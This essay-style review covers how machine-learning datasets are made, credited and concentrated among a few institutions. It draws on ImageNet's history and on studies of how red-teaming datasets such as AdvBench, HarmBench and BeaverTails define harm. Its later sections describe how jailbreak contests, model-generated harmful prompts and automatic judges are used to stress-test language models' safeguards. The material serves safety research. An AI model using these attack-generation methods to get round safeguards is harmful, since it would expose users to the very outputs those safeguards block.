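One participant in India had worked on a model to predict where poachers would strike, so that patrollers could get there first. The team trained the model on data about past attacks, not knowing that most of the attacks were missing from it.

The usual way of testing a model would not have revealed the gap, because the test data has the same gap as the training data. Suppose poachers carried out 100 attacks, but the records contain only the 30 that happened near a road. The developers train the model on 24 of these and test it on the other six. A model that always predicts the roadside would get all six right but miss the 70 attacks that happened elsewhere.

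When the team deployed its model, the patrollers objected that the predicted locations were wrong. The team learned how many attacks its data had left out only after working with the patrollers more closely. According to the participant, the patrollers were already short of resources and might have patrolled some areas too much and left others open to poachers if they had followed the predictions.

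By then, fixing the problem meant starting over. Others working on wildlife projects told Sambasivan and colleagues that they had to find out afterwards where poaching usually happened, where the water sources were, and whether a person in the data was a villager, a poacher or a wildlife professional. The patrollers could probably have answered many of these questions before anyone trained a model, since they recognised the mistakes when they saw the predictions.

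Sambasivan and colleagues classify this as a lack of subject expertise. They found that developers often consulted experts only to collect data or work out why a model had failed, and made other decisions without them, such as which records to discard. Authority matters differently here than in the labelling projects in Buenos Aires and Sofia. Nobody overruled the patrollers on a label, but the developers didn't ask them what the data should contain.

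### What people get rewarded for

Participants explained that new models lead to publications, citations and jobs. Improvements to data are hard to track, so managers and employers seldom reward them. Clients and funders were reluctant to pay for careful collection and labelling, and expected "magic" from the finished system. Some developers responded by tuning models to look good in demonstrations. University courses didn't help, because they taught with small, clean datasets. One American lecturer said computer scientists never receive training in data collection.

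People outside the AI team often had even less reason to care about the data. Developers asked nurses, patrollers and farmers to record data on top of their normal jobs, frequently without adequate pay. A community health worker in India earned 3,000 rupees a month however good the data was, and eventually stopped trying to collect good data. In another project, doctors found the recordings too long, and 25% to 30% of the recordings were useless for the analysis because they lasted less than ten minutes. The team had to explain why the length mattered.

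More money did not always solve this. A few participants said that field workers had invented data when they received no extra pay or were paid per task, and in a few cases high payments led people to collect too much of one kind of data. One team in India got better results by showing its partners the quality of their data as they collected it. As in the experiments on pay for labelling, data quality depended on whether people could tell what good work looked like, as well as on what they earned.

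Low credit for data work clearly explains some of these failures, but probably not most. The most common cause was changing physical conditions, for example when the weather moved a traffic camera and the system stopped recognising violations. A company that valued data work more could not prevent such changes, though it might check its cameras more often. Sambasivan and colleagues also had no comparison group of organisations that rewarded data work well, so they couldn't test whether such organisations have fewer cascades.

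Resources may matter more than attitudes. Eight of the 14 participants working in Africa reported cascades from conflicting rewards, compared with two of the 16 in the United States. American teams mostly started from existing sources such as satellite data and public datasets. Most teams in India and Africa had to collect data from scratch, so they depended on nurses and farmers who had other work to do. This could explain the gap even if both groups thought equally little of data work.

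### Data staff who do care about quality

By 2024, people working on large language models were putting much more emphasis on data. For *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024) interviewed ten colleagues at Google who worked with data for these models. All ten named data quality as their top priority and biggest challenge. One described a "big paradigm shift" away from focusing on volume.

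The participants nevertheless used simple methods. All checked data by looking at some examples in a spreadsheet, and one described reading the first ten and perhaps a few from the middle. Most also wrote their own code to analyse the data. They liked spreadsheets partly because they could share them with directors and lawyers, who reviewed sensitive data for safety training. The participants knew that people who pick examples by intuition tend to find what they expect.

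The division of labour between data and model teams also made cascades possible. One model developer said that their team assumed the data team had "fixed everything", and looked at the data only if the trained model behaved oddly. Another participant said that various teams contributed subsets of data that nobody really reviewed, because nobody could. Teams would find a fault late if it made the model behave oddly, as happened in the poaching project, and might never find it otherwise.

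The interviewees did not look down on data work, so low esteem can't be the whole explanation for weak checking. They had far too many examples to read and no agreed definition of quality. Tool builders thought the field was too new to have settled on good tools, while model developers found the existing tools too narrow for their needs. Both explanations suggest that technical difficulty matters more than values. But a company also decides how many people to assign to checking, and Qian and colleagues don't compare the resources of the data and model teams. Ten short interviews by colleagues at one company are also a small basis for conclusions about the industry.

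### Has data work gained credit?

Demand for data has grown. Scale AI, which sells labelled data, welcomed the research on cascades in *doing the data work* (2021) as the first it had found that tried to measure the effects of bad data. The company had a commercial interest in arguing that bad data does harm, but Mercor's growth and the rates now offered to lawyers suggest that customers have since accepted the argument.

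Paying for data work is different from crediting the people who do it. A requester that hides its name from the people who write its data, as Mercor's client did, is unlikely to credit them by name for the model. Treating data as a commercial asset may even reduce credit, because a company that has paid a lot for a dataset has good reason to keep it secret, and other researchers can't cite or admire a dataset they don't know about.

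Academic credit for data work has improved in some ways. NeurIPS now has a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks, and several of the dataset creators Orr and Crawford interviewed praised it for drawing attention to their work. But a separate track can also keep data papers apart from the most prestigious ones. Sambasivan and colleagues complained in 2021 that conferences relegated datasets to tracks outside the mainstream.

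Even successful dataset creators felt that others undervalued their work. Orr and Crawford found many of their participants by looking for the most cited datasets. One of them, Wang, helped create GLUE and SuperGLUE, two well-known language benchmarks, and still described data work as "broadly undervalued". McAuley, who created a dataset of Amazon reviews, saw dataset development as "just something people do" rather than a field. Only 18 of the 47 creators the researchers contacted agreed to an interview, and those with a complaint may have been more willing to talk. The interviews date from 2022, before much of the recent growth in spending. Neither these interviews nor the Google ones tracked promotions or authorship over time, so the evidence that companies pay more for data is much stronger than the evidence that the people who make it get more recognition.

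Sambasivan and colleagues suggested that employers should count collecting, documenting and repairing data towards promotion, as they do good software engineering. This could help engineers, but not a nurse or patroller who works for a different organisation. For these workers, the researchers proposed sharing rewards through joint publications. But according to their own interviews, senior managers at partner organisations were already getting joint publications and media attention from AI projects, while the frontline workers who collected the data were not.

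## How do a few institutions come to supply the datasets others use?

Publishing a dataset doesn't guarantee much recognition either. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, 83% of datasets had fewer than 100 downloads in 2024, according to *We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025). A few datasets get most of the use, and a small number of institutions made many of those few.

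### How a dataset becomes standard

Suppose a well-funded university laboratory pays for 200,000 labelled comments and releases them free, with a paper reporting that its own model labels 80% of them correctly. A second team with a new method then tests it on the laboratory's dataset, because if the method scored 84% on the team's own comments, nobody could tell whether the method was better or the comments were easier.

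A third team wants to detect bullying in school chat groups, and the existing dataset of comments from a video site is a poor match. But new data would cost money, and because reviewers now expect a comparison with both earlier scores, the team would also have to rerun both earlier methods on it. The team reuses the old dataset and publishes a third score, which gives a fourth team even more reason to do the same.

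A laboratory can come to supply the datasets others use because it can afford to build them, even if its name doesn't impress anyone.

Cech, Wegen and colleagues (2024), in *Standardness Clouds Meaning*, point out that no process exists for deciding which datasets become standard. A dataset often becomes standard because it was the first in its area or because an influential paper used it. They looked at 15 papers published since 2015 that used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000 messages from the 1990s sorted by discussion group. None of the papers analysed whether the collection suited its purpose. Cech and colleagues chose the papers through Google Scholar and don't present them as a systematic sample. Some of the papers' authors may also have had good reasons for choosing the collection that they didn't write down, a possibility that *FINALLY* (2026) raises about dataset choices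 in research on recommender systems.

A dataset that people use out of habit can also be good. Cech and colleagues examined MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found its labels well defined.

The evidence about reviewers is more anecdotal. *A quest through interconnected datasets* (2024) reports that NeurIPS rejected an earlier version of Birhane and colleagues' study of the values in influential papers as "not surprising or deep". It also reports that reviewers criticised an analysis of ImageNet for proposing no new method. If this is typical, researchers gain more by beating a score on a standard dataset than by questioning the dataset's quality.

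### How to measure concentration

Researchers usually measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything.

Suppose five institutions account for 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50 of 100 dataset uses. To calculate the coefficient, take the difference between every pair of institutions: 5 between the first two, 45 between the first and the last, and so on. The ten differences add up to 200. The formula counts each pair in both directions, which makes 400, and divides by twice the square of the number of institutions times their average use:

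400 ÷ (2 × 5² × 20) = 0.40

If each institution had 20 uses, all the differences would be zero and so would the coefficient. With only five institutions, the coefficient can't rise above 0.80, even if one of them has all 100 uses. Some researchers correct for this by multiplying the coefficient by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of institutions. Here that is 5/4, which raises 0.40 to 0.50.

### Twelve institutions and half the uses

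*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) is the main study of concentration in dataset use. It draws on Papers With Code, a public catalogue that volunteers and Facebook's AI researchers maintained. The catalogue linked papers to the datasets they used and to tasks such as face recognition. The researchers downloaded it in June 2021 and studied the years 2015 to 2020.

The researchers calculated how unevenly papers used the available datasets for each of 133 tasks. By 2020, the median task had a corrected Gini coefficient of 0.60. For comparison, they cite World Bank income coefficients of about 0.41 for the United States and 0.63 for South Africa. Using a statistical model that adjusted for each task's size and age, they estimated that concentration had risen by 0.113 over the period. Communications of the ACM, reporting on the same research, adds that only eight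 datasets each appeared in the catalogue more than 500 times, while most appeared in fewer than ten papers.

Koch and colleagues then assigned each dataset to the institution of its paper's last author. They counted each dataset a paper used separately, so a paper that tests a model on three datasets counts as three uses. Twelve institutions, mostly Western, had introduced the datasets behind more than half of the 43,140 uses. The Gini coefficient for institutions had risen above 0.80.

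The researchers also measured how often people used datasets made for another task. The table shows the figure for the median task in each field.

| Field | Use of datasets made for another task | Datasets in use that were made for the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

In most fields, researchers kept making datasets for their own task but more often used datasets made for other tasks. Only 7.49% of papers on generating images tested their models on datasets built for that purpose. Such reuse isn't always a fault, because some teams added new labels to an old dataset to suit the new task. The catalogue doesn't distinguish these teams from those that used the dataset unchanged.

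Language research was the exception. Its researchers borrowed much less, and concentration on a few datasets grew more slowly or perhaps not at all, since the direction of the trend depended on the statistical model. Koch and colleagues suggest this may be because language tasks had larger communities or because text was easier to collect and label. If the second explanation is right, cost would matter more than prestige, because researchers apparently make their own datasets when they can do so cheaply, even if famous ones are available. But the study didn't measure what datasets cost.

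The study didn't measure the datasets' quality either, so it can't show whether people chose them because of who had made them. Koch and colleagues suspect that successful benchmarks and the elite institutions behind them attract ever more attention, and that this lets a few organisations influence what the field works on. They acknowledge that their study couldn't test whether organisations gain this influence. Their best example is face recognition, where corporations, the American military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of the eight leading datasets. One of the four, MS-Celeb-1M, was later withdrawn in a dispute over privacy.

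### How ImageNet became a standard

ImageNet, a collection of about 14.2 million labelled pictures, became one of the most influential datasets in AI without generous initial funding. Denton and colleagues called for histories of datasets in 2020 and traced ImageNet's development in *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021). They relied on its creators' papers, talks and slides. They had no records from the people who labelled the pictures, because hardly any exist.

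The categories came from WordNet, a database of English words that the psychologist George Miller began building in 1985. About twenty years later, Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who worked on WordNet, told Fei-Fei Li, a junior professor at Princeton, about an abandoned plan to find a picture for every concept in it. Li decided to collect about a thousand pictures for each. According to Princeton Engineering, the two women were neighbours. Although anyone could have used WordNet, working at Princeton evidently helped Li.

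Senior colleagues advised Li against building ImageNet, and her applications for federal grants failed. Her team first had undergraduates check the pictures, then calculated that the job would take 19 years. According to slides that ImageNet's creators presented in 2017, the calculation assumed 40,000 concepts, 10,000 candidate pictures for each, three people checking every picture, and a speed of two pictures a second. That comes to 600 million seconds, or about 19 years.

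The 19-year estimate assumes one person working 24 hours a day. At the same speed, a hundred students working 40 hours a week could have finished in about ten months. The main obstacle was the cost of about 167,000 hours of work. The team considered having an algorithm do part of the sorting, but decided that the labels would then be no better than the algorithms of the time.

The dataset's creators solved the problem with Amazon Mechanical Turk, where 49,000 workers in 167 countries checked the pictures between 2007 and 2010. Li later called the platform a "Godsend". The creators didn't disclose what they paid the workers. In a 2010 slide deck, they asked whether they were "exploiting chained prisoners" and answered with figures suggesting that most workers did such tasks on top of a full-time job.

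*Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) describes how workers labelled pictures for ImageNet. Each worker saw a concept such as "Burmese cat", its WordNet definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of pictures from web searches, then confirmed which pictures showed the concept. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that the task offered no alternative labels, so a worker who thought a picture showed another breed could only reject it.

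ImageNet's creators estimated that only about 10% of the search results were accurate before workers checked them. Tiny Images, an earlier collection, had also combined WordNet with web searches but didn't include this checking. ImageNet's quality therefore depended heavily on the workers, whom its creators praised as a group but didn't name.

ImageNet's size mattered too. It had 21,841 categories, while the main earlier benchmark, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 pictures. In 2010 ImageNet's creators began a yearly competition using 1,000 of its categories. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, report that in 2011 the leading programs failed on about 25% of pictures, where failure meant that none of a program's five best guesses was right. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto cut this to 16%.

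That result led much of the field to adopt both neural networks and very large datasets. Other researchers built an "ImageNet" for music and another for three-dimensional shapes, and the second also took its categories from WordNet. Denton and colleagues call this the naturalisation of a whole dataset, including the methods behind it.

ImageNet deserved much of its success because it was far larger than its predecessors and people had checked its labels. Its success is therefore weak evidence that prestige makes a dataset standard, and better evidence that resources do, if resources include access to cheap labour.

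### The word list outlives its correction

Miller's team had compiled WordNet to organise words, so it included slurs and many words for things nobody can see in a photograph, such as "debtor" and "snob". ImageNet inherited these words as categories for pictures of people, although nobody on its team needed a category for snobs. In the faces project in Sofia, by contrast, the requester sent a list of ethnicities for its own product.

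*Large image datasets* (2020) calls this the "WordNet effect" and finds it in Tiny Images and in a collection from the Chinese company Tencent. One old word list could thus put the same faults into several datasets that seemed independent.

After critics publicised ImageNet's categories of people, its creators cut them from 2,832 to 158 and released a new version in 2021. Luccioni and Crawford then examined 65 models in a popular software library. Only one had been trained on the new version, although 20 of the models came out after it did. Twenty-four had been trained on the 2011 version, which the official website no longer offered.

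Developers may not have known about the change, or may have wanted to compare their results with older ones. The creators could correct their own copy but had little control over copies other people already had.

### Where datasets come from now

Newer audits cover more kinds of data than Koch and colleagues did, but they count different things, so their figures don't form a single trend.

Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, traced 3,916 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024 to 659 organisations in 67 countries. Organisations in North America and Europe accounted for 93% of the text, 61% of the hours of speech and 60% of the hours of video. African and South American organisations accounted for less than 0.2% of each. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, across the makers' countries was 0.92 for text,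 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video. The number of countries represented had grown every year, but none of the coefficients had changed significantly since 2013.

Measuring by volume gives a lot of weight to a few enormous collections. For example, Asian organisations made 39% of the speech data, mostly because of one dataset. Longpre and colleagues also found that universities and other academic organisations made 71% of video releases but only 16% of text releases, so the institutions that dominate one kind of data may not dominate another.

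*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) covers 248 language model benchmarks listed in a registry in June 2025. The United States, China and the United Kingdom had produced 83% of them. The researchers scored each institution's "authority" by combining citations of its benchmarks with the number of developers who had bookmarked the code. Three institutions held nearly half the total authority.

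That last figure is shaky because the researchers used a language model to identify each author's institution from the paper's title and year. When the model lacks that information, it may well name a famous institution, which would exaggerate the concentration. The study also gives the Gini coefficient for authority as 0.89 in one place and 0.675 in another. The general pattern probably holds despite these problems, but relying on the exact shares would be unwise.

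Production looks less concentrated in *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026), which compiled 13,462 records of language datasets from papers in one large research archive. Among the datasets that clearly represented a particular country, the United States had 21.3% of the links between a dataset and a country that produced it, and the top ten countries had 61%. The American share is probably too low, because the researchers couldn't assign most datasets to a country they represent, and the unassigned ones were more often in English. The figures also count every dataset equally, regardless of how many people use it.

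Nwatu and colleagues found that, of 62 countries with enough data, 39 appeared mostly in datasets that foreign institutions had made without a domestic partner. Only 11% of the datasets representing Egypt involved an Egyptian institution, compared with 75% for China. Countries with more universities tended to appear in more datasets (a correlation of 0.65). This fits the idea that resources matter, though richer countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways. Foreign institutions may also employ researchers from the country concerned, so datasets made abroad aren't necessarily made by outsiders.

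Dataset use is more concentrated in English than dataset supply is. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English-only datasets made up 57.4% of the volume on Hugging Face but 79.4% of all downloads. In November 2025 their share of downloads was lower, at 67.6%, while datasets that combined English with other languages had gained share. This suggests that download habits can change, though one month isn't enough to establish a trend.

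The material inside datasets also comes from a limited set of places. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) examined five large collections of captioned images and found that Europe, North America and Oceania accounted for between 60.9% and 76.5% of the sources it could locate. The United States was the largest source in four collections. Iceland was the largest in the fifth, with about 10%, which probably reflects where websites are registered or hosted more than where people took the pictures.

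### What shared datasets are good for

Koch and colleagues worry about concentration but also give a good defence of it. A dataset needs many users before anyone can tell whether it measures something worthwhile. Shared datasets also let researchers compare methods quickly, without waiting for slower forms of judgement such as peer review. And only a few institutions have access to some data, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars, so others can work with it only if those institutions share it.

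Shared datasets save poorer groups money. A small laboratory that downloads ImageNet gets free checking work that Li's team couldn't afford to pay students to do. If every group had to build its own data, the richest would probably dominate even more.

Comparison is harder in practice than this defence implies. Luccioni and Crawford found that a public ranking of ImageNet results mixed scores from several versions of the dataset. 20 Newsgroups has three versions, and Cech and colleagues found that papers seldom discussed the differences. Researchers can also tune their models too closely to one test. When a team collected new pictures in 2019 by following ImageNet's original procedure, leading models scored lower on them than on the original pictures. The models may have adapted to the old pictures, or the new ones may have been slightly harder.

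Cebrian and colleagues also defend concentration, calling it "coordination infrastructure" for a field with more and more models, but they measured only how concentrated benchmarks were, not whether concentration had made models easier to compare. In their simulation, researchers were more likely to choose benchmarks that were already popular, yet introducing new benchmarks even at a low rate sharply reduced concentration. This result is hard to reconcile with their own data, in which many new benchmarks appeared while concentration stayed about the same.

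The case for sharing datasets is strongest when people agree on the right answers, as they do about handwritten digits. It is weaker for insults or dangerous advice, because a group that saves money by reusing a dataset also accepts someone else's definition of harm. Safety researchers make this tradeoff when they reuse AdvBench, HarmBench or BeaverTails (a collection of answers labelled for harm).

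Researchers can also share datasets without relying on the same few institutions to make them all. Koch and colleagues welcomed the separate NeurIPS track for dataset papers but doubted that more datasets would be enough, since most tasks already had plenty that few people used. They recommended substantial funding for people at poorer institutions to build high-quality datasets. That would help with the first step of the cycle, but other researchers would still need a reason to switch from a dataset for which they already have years of scores.

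## How do researchers build adversarial datasets for language models?

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse datasets like AdvBench, HarmBench and BeaverTails, and showed where many of the definitions of harm in such datasets come from.

They searched Hugging Face and Papers With Code for red-teaming datasets about ordinary language, leaving out work on images, mathematics and code. This gave them 107 possible participants, whom they ranked by how often their work had been downloaded, bookmarked or cited. They invited 76, starting from the top, and 22 agreed to an interview of 40 to 60 minutes. Twelve had created datasets and ten had reused existing ones.

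All 22 participants had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. The others included a postdoc, an entrepreneur, an undergraduate and a high school student. Nine participants worked in the United States, and the rest worked in seven other countries. The study identifies them only by number, from P1 to P22.

The sample suits a study of influential datasets, but a search of code and paper repositories will mostly find people trained in computing. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), a study of 28 people who deliberately got language models to produce adversarial content, included a wider range of jobs. The 2026 search was also unlikely to find paid attack writers, who are usually anonymous. The interviews may also be fairly old. P8 described the field as about a year and a half old, counting from ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, so that interview probably took place in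 2024.

### Reusing, writing and collecting

Participants who reused a dataset chose it for different reasons. P2 and P18 had few datasets to choose from at the time. P16 picked one that earlier publications had used, to make comparisons with them fair. Researchers in other fields keep using old benchmarks for the same reason.

Researchers usually take their definition of harm from the data they reuse. P2 and P10 took harmful instructions from AdvBench, and P20 used BeaverTails, which sorts harm into 14 categories. Researchers can also take a definition from a tool. P19 used OpenAI's moderation software to search recorded conversations, then kept only the prompts whose answers Llama Guard, a safety classifier, rated as harmful. P22 used a classifier from an earlier project on offensive chatbots and acknowledged that it had "inherited" that project's definition of toxicity.

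People who reuse data still choose what to include. P2 took mostly requests for illegal advice and considered fake news about celebrities less serious. Someone who samples 90 prompts about crime and 10 about false rumours keeps the source's categories but changes how much each one counts.

Researchers who write a dataset from scratch usually start with categories from a published taxonomy. P1, a research scientist in Israel, first asked what the system was for, since an insurance company's chatbot needs different tests than a general assistant does. To cover many topics, P1 had a language model write prompts for particular risk categories. P1 also added prompts written by people, which P1 considered more nuanced.

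One of P1's projects, which tested how models handle stigmas, is the study's clearest case of a few people's judgement deciding what a dataset contains. The team collected stigmas by asking people and reading papers, then kept only the ones that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. The study doesn't list the stigmas the team dropped, which may have been only odd or duplicate entries. But a stigma attached to a caste, for example, could easily fail that test and still matter to hundreds of millions of people.

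Developers can easily change a published taxonomy. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes how the developers of an open language model extended a 2023 taxonomy from six main types of harm and 60 categories to eight types and more than 120 categories. They wanted to cover harms that depend on culture or region. Six annotators with bachelor's degrees then wrote about 1,200 prompts to fit the longer list, and the developers added several existing datasets.

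Four of the 22 participants collected conversations between people and models. P3 ran contests in which people tried to break a model's safeguards, and P13 held sessions to test models in Spanish and Basque. P19 studied real conversations with a chatbot. P21 gathered posts from an online community that discussed how to "tame" a social chatbot.

Somebody has to read the conversations and decide which are harmful. P13 fixed 22 categories before the sessions began, which made the assessment systematic but could miss unexpected harms. P21 read the material first and then sorted it into six kinds of risk. This approach can catch unexpected harms, but another reader might have sorted the material differently. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues mention no case in which the people who had the conversations helped to classify them.

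### How separate are the three routes?

The researchers sorted participants into creators and reusers before the interviews, but these labels often don't fit what participants then described. P10, P16, P19 and P20 count as creators, yet all four drew on existing datasets. P21 counts as a reuser but collected the forum posts. Inherited definitions of harm are therefore probably more common than the count of ten reusers suggests, because a team can publish a new dataset that keeps an older definition.

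*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) supports this with a much larger sample of 144 open text datasets on the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. In 2023, ten of the 43 new datasets (23%) reused older data. In 2024, 34 of 59 did (58%), and ten of those consisted entirely of reused data. Some increase was likely anyway, since there was much more data to reuse by 2024.

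The reviewers see the trend as a sign the field is maturing, while Alvarado Garcia and colleagues worry that it passes on unexamined definitions. Both could be right. The review also covers tests of social bias and moral judgement, so the shares for adversarial datasets alone may differ.

Roughly half of the 144 datasets were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. When researchers write their own datasets, the requester and the data worker are the same person, so nobody has to send a doubtful prompt up a chain of managers, as at the annotation company in Buenos Aires, or risk a ban for disagreeing. Only a few datasets contained natural conversations with a model. Language models generated all the text in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023.

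### Four widely used datasets

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare four well-known datasets, but several of their entries don't match the papers that describe those datasets. The table below gives the corrected entries.

| Dataset | Makers | Size | Source of prompts | What counts as harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF (2022) | Anthropic | About 42,000 comparisons of replies for harmlessness and 44,000 for helpfulness | Crowdworkers talking to Anthropic's models | Whatever a crowdworker judged to be the more harmful of two replies |
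| AdvBench (2023) | Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions | 500 harmful statements and 521 harmful instructions | A language model imitating examples that the researchers wrote | Resemblance to the researchers' examples |
| BeaverTails (2023) | Peking University | 30,207 question-answer pairs in the first release and 99,734 in the second | Mostly the opening questions of Anthropic's red-team conversations | A risk in any of 14 categories |
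| HarmBench (2024) | Center for AI Safety, three American universities and Microsoft | 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text only | The researchers, guided by four companies' usage policies | A breach of law or widely held norms, in seven categories |

The study lists HH-RLHF as having about 38,000 comparisons and cites the paper by Ganguli and colleagues about Anthropic's paid attackers. That paper reports 38,961 whole attack conversations, not comparisons. Anthropic released the conversations in the same online repository as the comparisons, which may explain the mix-up. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the sizes of the two sets of comparisons.

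In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers produced the harmlessness data by trying to get harmful replies and choosing the more harmful of those offered. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately didn't define "harmful" because they considered the idea complex and subjective. They gave the attackers a short list of example topics and let them judge what counted as harmful.

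Leaving harm undefined is nearly the opposite of the approach in the Sofia faces project, where the requester sent a fixed list of ethnicities. But it makes the definition depend on who takes the job. Of the 115 attackers who answered a demographic survey, 94 were white, ten were Black and one was Hispanic.

The study mentions only the 500 statements in AdvBench and leaves out the instructions, which P2 and P10 used. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) also uses the instructions in its tests.

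*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench. The dataset's makers wrote 100 statements and 50 instructions themselves, then repeatedly showed an uncensored language model five of these, picked at random, and asked for ten more like them.

The definition of harm in AdvBench comes from a small number of examples that a few researchers thought of. P2 complained that many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially, as one would expect from this method. The workers in Parmar and colleagues' study also copied the wording of the examples they saw.

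The study attributes the prompts in BeaverTails to collections of OpenAI jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and to community red teaming, but Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, name Anthropic's red-team data and one other source. The study also gives the size of only the first release.

Ji and colleagues' summary refers to 333,963 question-answer pairs, but this is a count of labels, since the paper later gives 99,734 unique pairs, each labelled by 3.34 people on average.

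*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 behaviours, which are descriptions of things a model should refuse to do. An attack method turns each behaviour into one or more test cases, so the number of test cases depends on the method. The study lists about 2,400 test cases.

More importantly, the study wrongly traces the definition of harm to earlier taxonomies and academic frameworks. Mazeika and colleagues did draw on academic research, but they began with the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, which they had GPT-4 combine into one summary. Several of the researchers then used this summary as a guide to write behaviours that "most reasonable people" would not want a public model to exhibit. They also removed or changed requests that many people would make for innocent reasons.

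These errors don't affect what the interviewees said. But a reader who trusted the study's table would miss its best evidence of institutional influence, which is that four companies' rules shaped a public test of models, including Meta's.

Company policies are a defensible starting point because they are public, cover many kinds of misuse, and draw on the companies' thinking about what people actually try to do with chatbots. But acceptable use policies set rules for customers, so a test based on them will concentrate on malicious users and may reveal little about the risk of bad advice to a lonely teenager who means no harm. *SafetyPrompts* likewise says that tests built around jailbreaks miss the risks to vulnerable people with no bad intentions.

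### What exactly does a later user inherit?

Suppose an American crowdworker in 2022 opens a conversation with Anthropic's model by asking about tax fraud. She continues for four turns, marking the worse of two replies each time. Ji and colleagues later use only her opening question for BeaverTails. Alpaca-7B, a small language model, writes several new answers to it, and an annotator checks each one against the dataset's 14 harm categories.

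Researchers who use BeaverTails work with subjects that crowdworkers chose, but not with the crowdworkers' judgements of the replies. The Peking University team applied its own definition of harm, taking some inspiration for its categories from Anthropic's work.

The topics attackers choose can greatly affect what a dataset covers. Ji and colleagues report that BeaverTails has too little data on child abuse and animal abuse. One possible reason is that Anthropic's attackers could avoid topics they couldn't tolerate, though the paper doesn't establish this. The 14 categories alone could not have filled the gap, because a category stays nearly empty if hardly anyone asks questions that belong in it.

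Other benchmarks have also reused HarmBench's data and categories. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) introduces a benchmark whose first experiment used HarmBench's data and all seven of its categories. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports that HELM Safety, a public set of safety tests, still included HarmBench's text prompts in June 2026. Of those prompts, 398 could be analysed, and 100 of the 398 were about copyright.

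P7 removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because their labels didn't match his understanding of a copyright violation. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues present this as a case of labelling errors, but it looks much more like a disagreement about what harm is. HarmBench contains exactly 100 copyright prompts, so P7 removed an entire category that its makers had chosen to include. Mazeika and colleagues explain that their categories reflect what regulators were discussing and what people were suing AI companies over. P7 and P19 found it hard to say whether it is wrong for a model to give somebody the lyrics of a pop song.

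Removing a category changes the results. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to five of HarmBench's 100 copyright prompts and 60 of its other 300 text prompts. Its attack success rate is 16.25% on the full set and 20% on P7's version, which leaves out the copyright prompts. A team using either version could truthfully report that it had used HarmBench.

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) also dropped the copyright prompts, but did so because even models with full safety training did badly on them. Keeping the prompts would have made models look worse in that study, whereas in the example above it makes the model look better.

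Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that participants rarely challenged a definition once it was built into a dataset. That seems broadly right, although P7 did challenge one, and P2 and P20 complained about repetitive prompts. But they could not easily change the dataset for everyone else. P7's version has 300 text prompts, and HELM Safety's version still has the copyright category. Similarly, many developers kept using ImageNet's old categories of people after its creators had removed them.

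The influence of these public datasets on commercial models is also uncertain. Röttger and colleagues examined 29 releases of leading models as of July 2024 and found that 16 reported safety results, 11 of them using undisclosed data. Anthropic's red-team data appeared in three releases, and neither AdvBench nor HarmBench was among the five most-used datasets. Researchers may take their definitions of harm from AdvBench while companies test their products against private lists that outsiders cannot read.

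### How the researchers judged the answers

Once a team has its prompts, it has to decide which answers are harmful, which participants found difficult. An answer can begin with a refusal and then give the harmful information, or mix harmless passages with harmful ones. A prompt may draw a harmful answer from one model but not another, or do so only once.

P10 pointed out that some apparently successful attacks are harmless in practice, because the model gives dangerous-sounding instructions that are wrong or made up. Mazeika and colleagues count such answers as successful attacks if the model clearly tried to do what the prompt asked. They want to measure whether a model's safeguards hold, separately from how capable it is, so that a model too weak to write working malware isn't mistaken for a safe one.

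That is a sensible rule for testing safeguards, but it makes the attack success rate a poor measure of danger. HarmBench also doesn't apply the rule to copyright prompts, where an attack counts as successful only if the answer contains the protected text. The overall score combines the two standards, and a reader can't tell this from the score alone.

Participants used automatic judges mainly because they had too many answers to read. P3's contests, for example, produced more than two million interactions. P2 read some answers to find patterns, then used those patterns to write instructions for a stronger language model, which judged the rest. P10 combined three judges, including one that only looked for particular words, hoping they would make up for each other's weaknesses.

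They also saw problems with these judges. P10 had found that a judge could give different scores to the same prompt. P19 said that the better judges were expensive to run and that researchers should test a judge on their task before relying on it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues add that every project that uses a popular judge adopts the same threshold for harm. A team could therefore write new prompts and its own taxonomy but still score answers by someone else's definition of harm.

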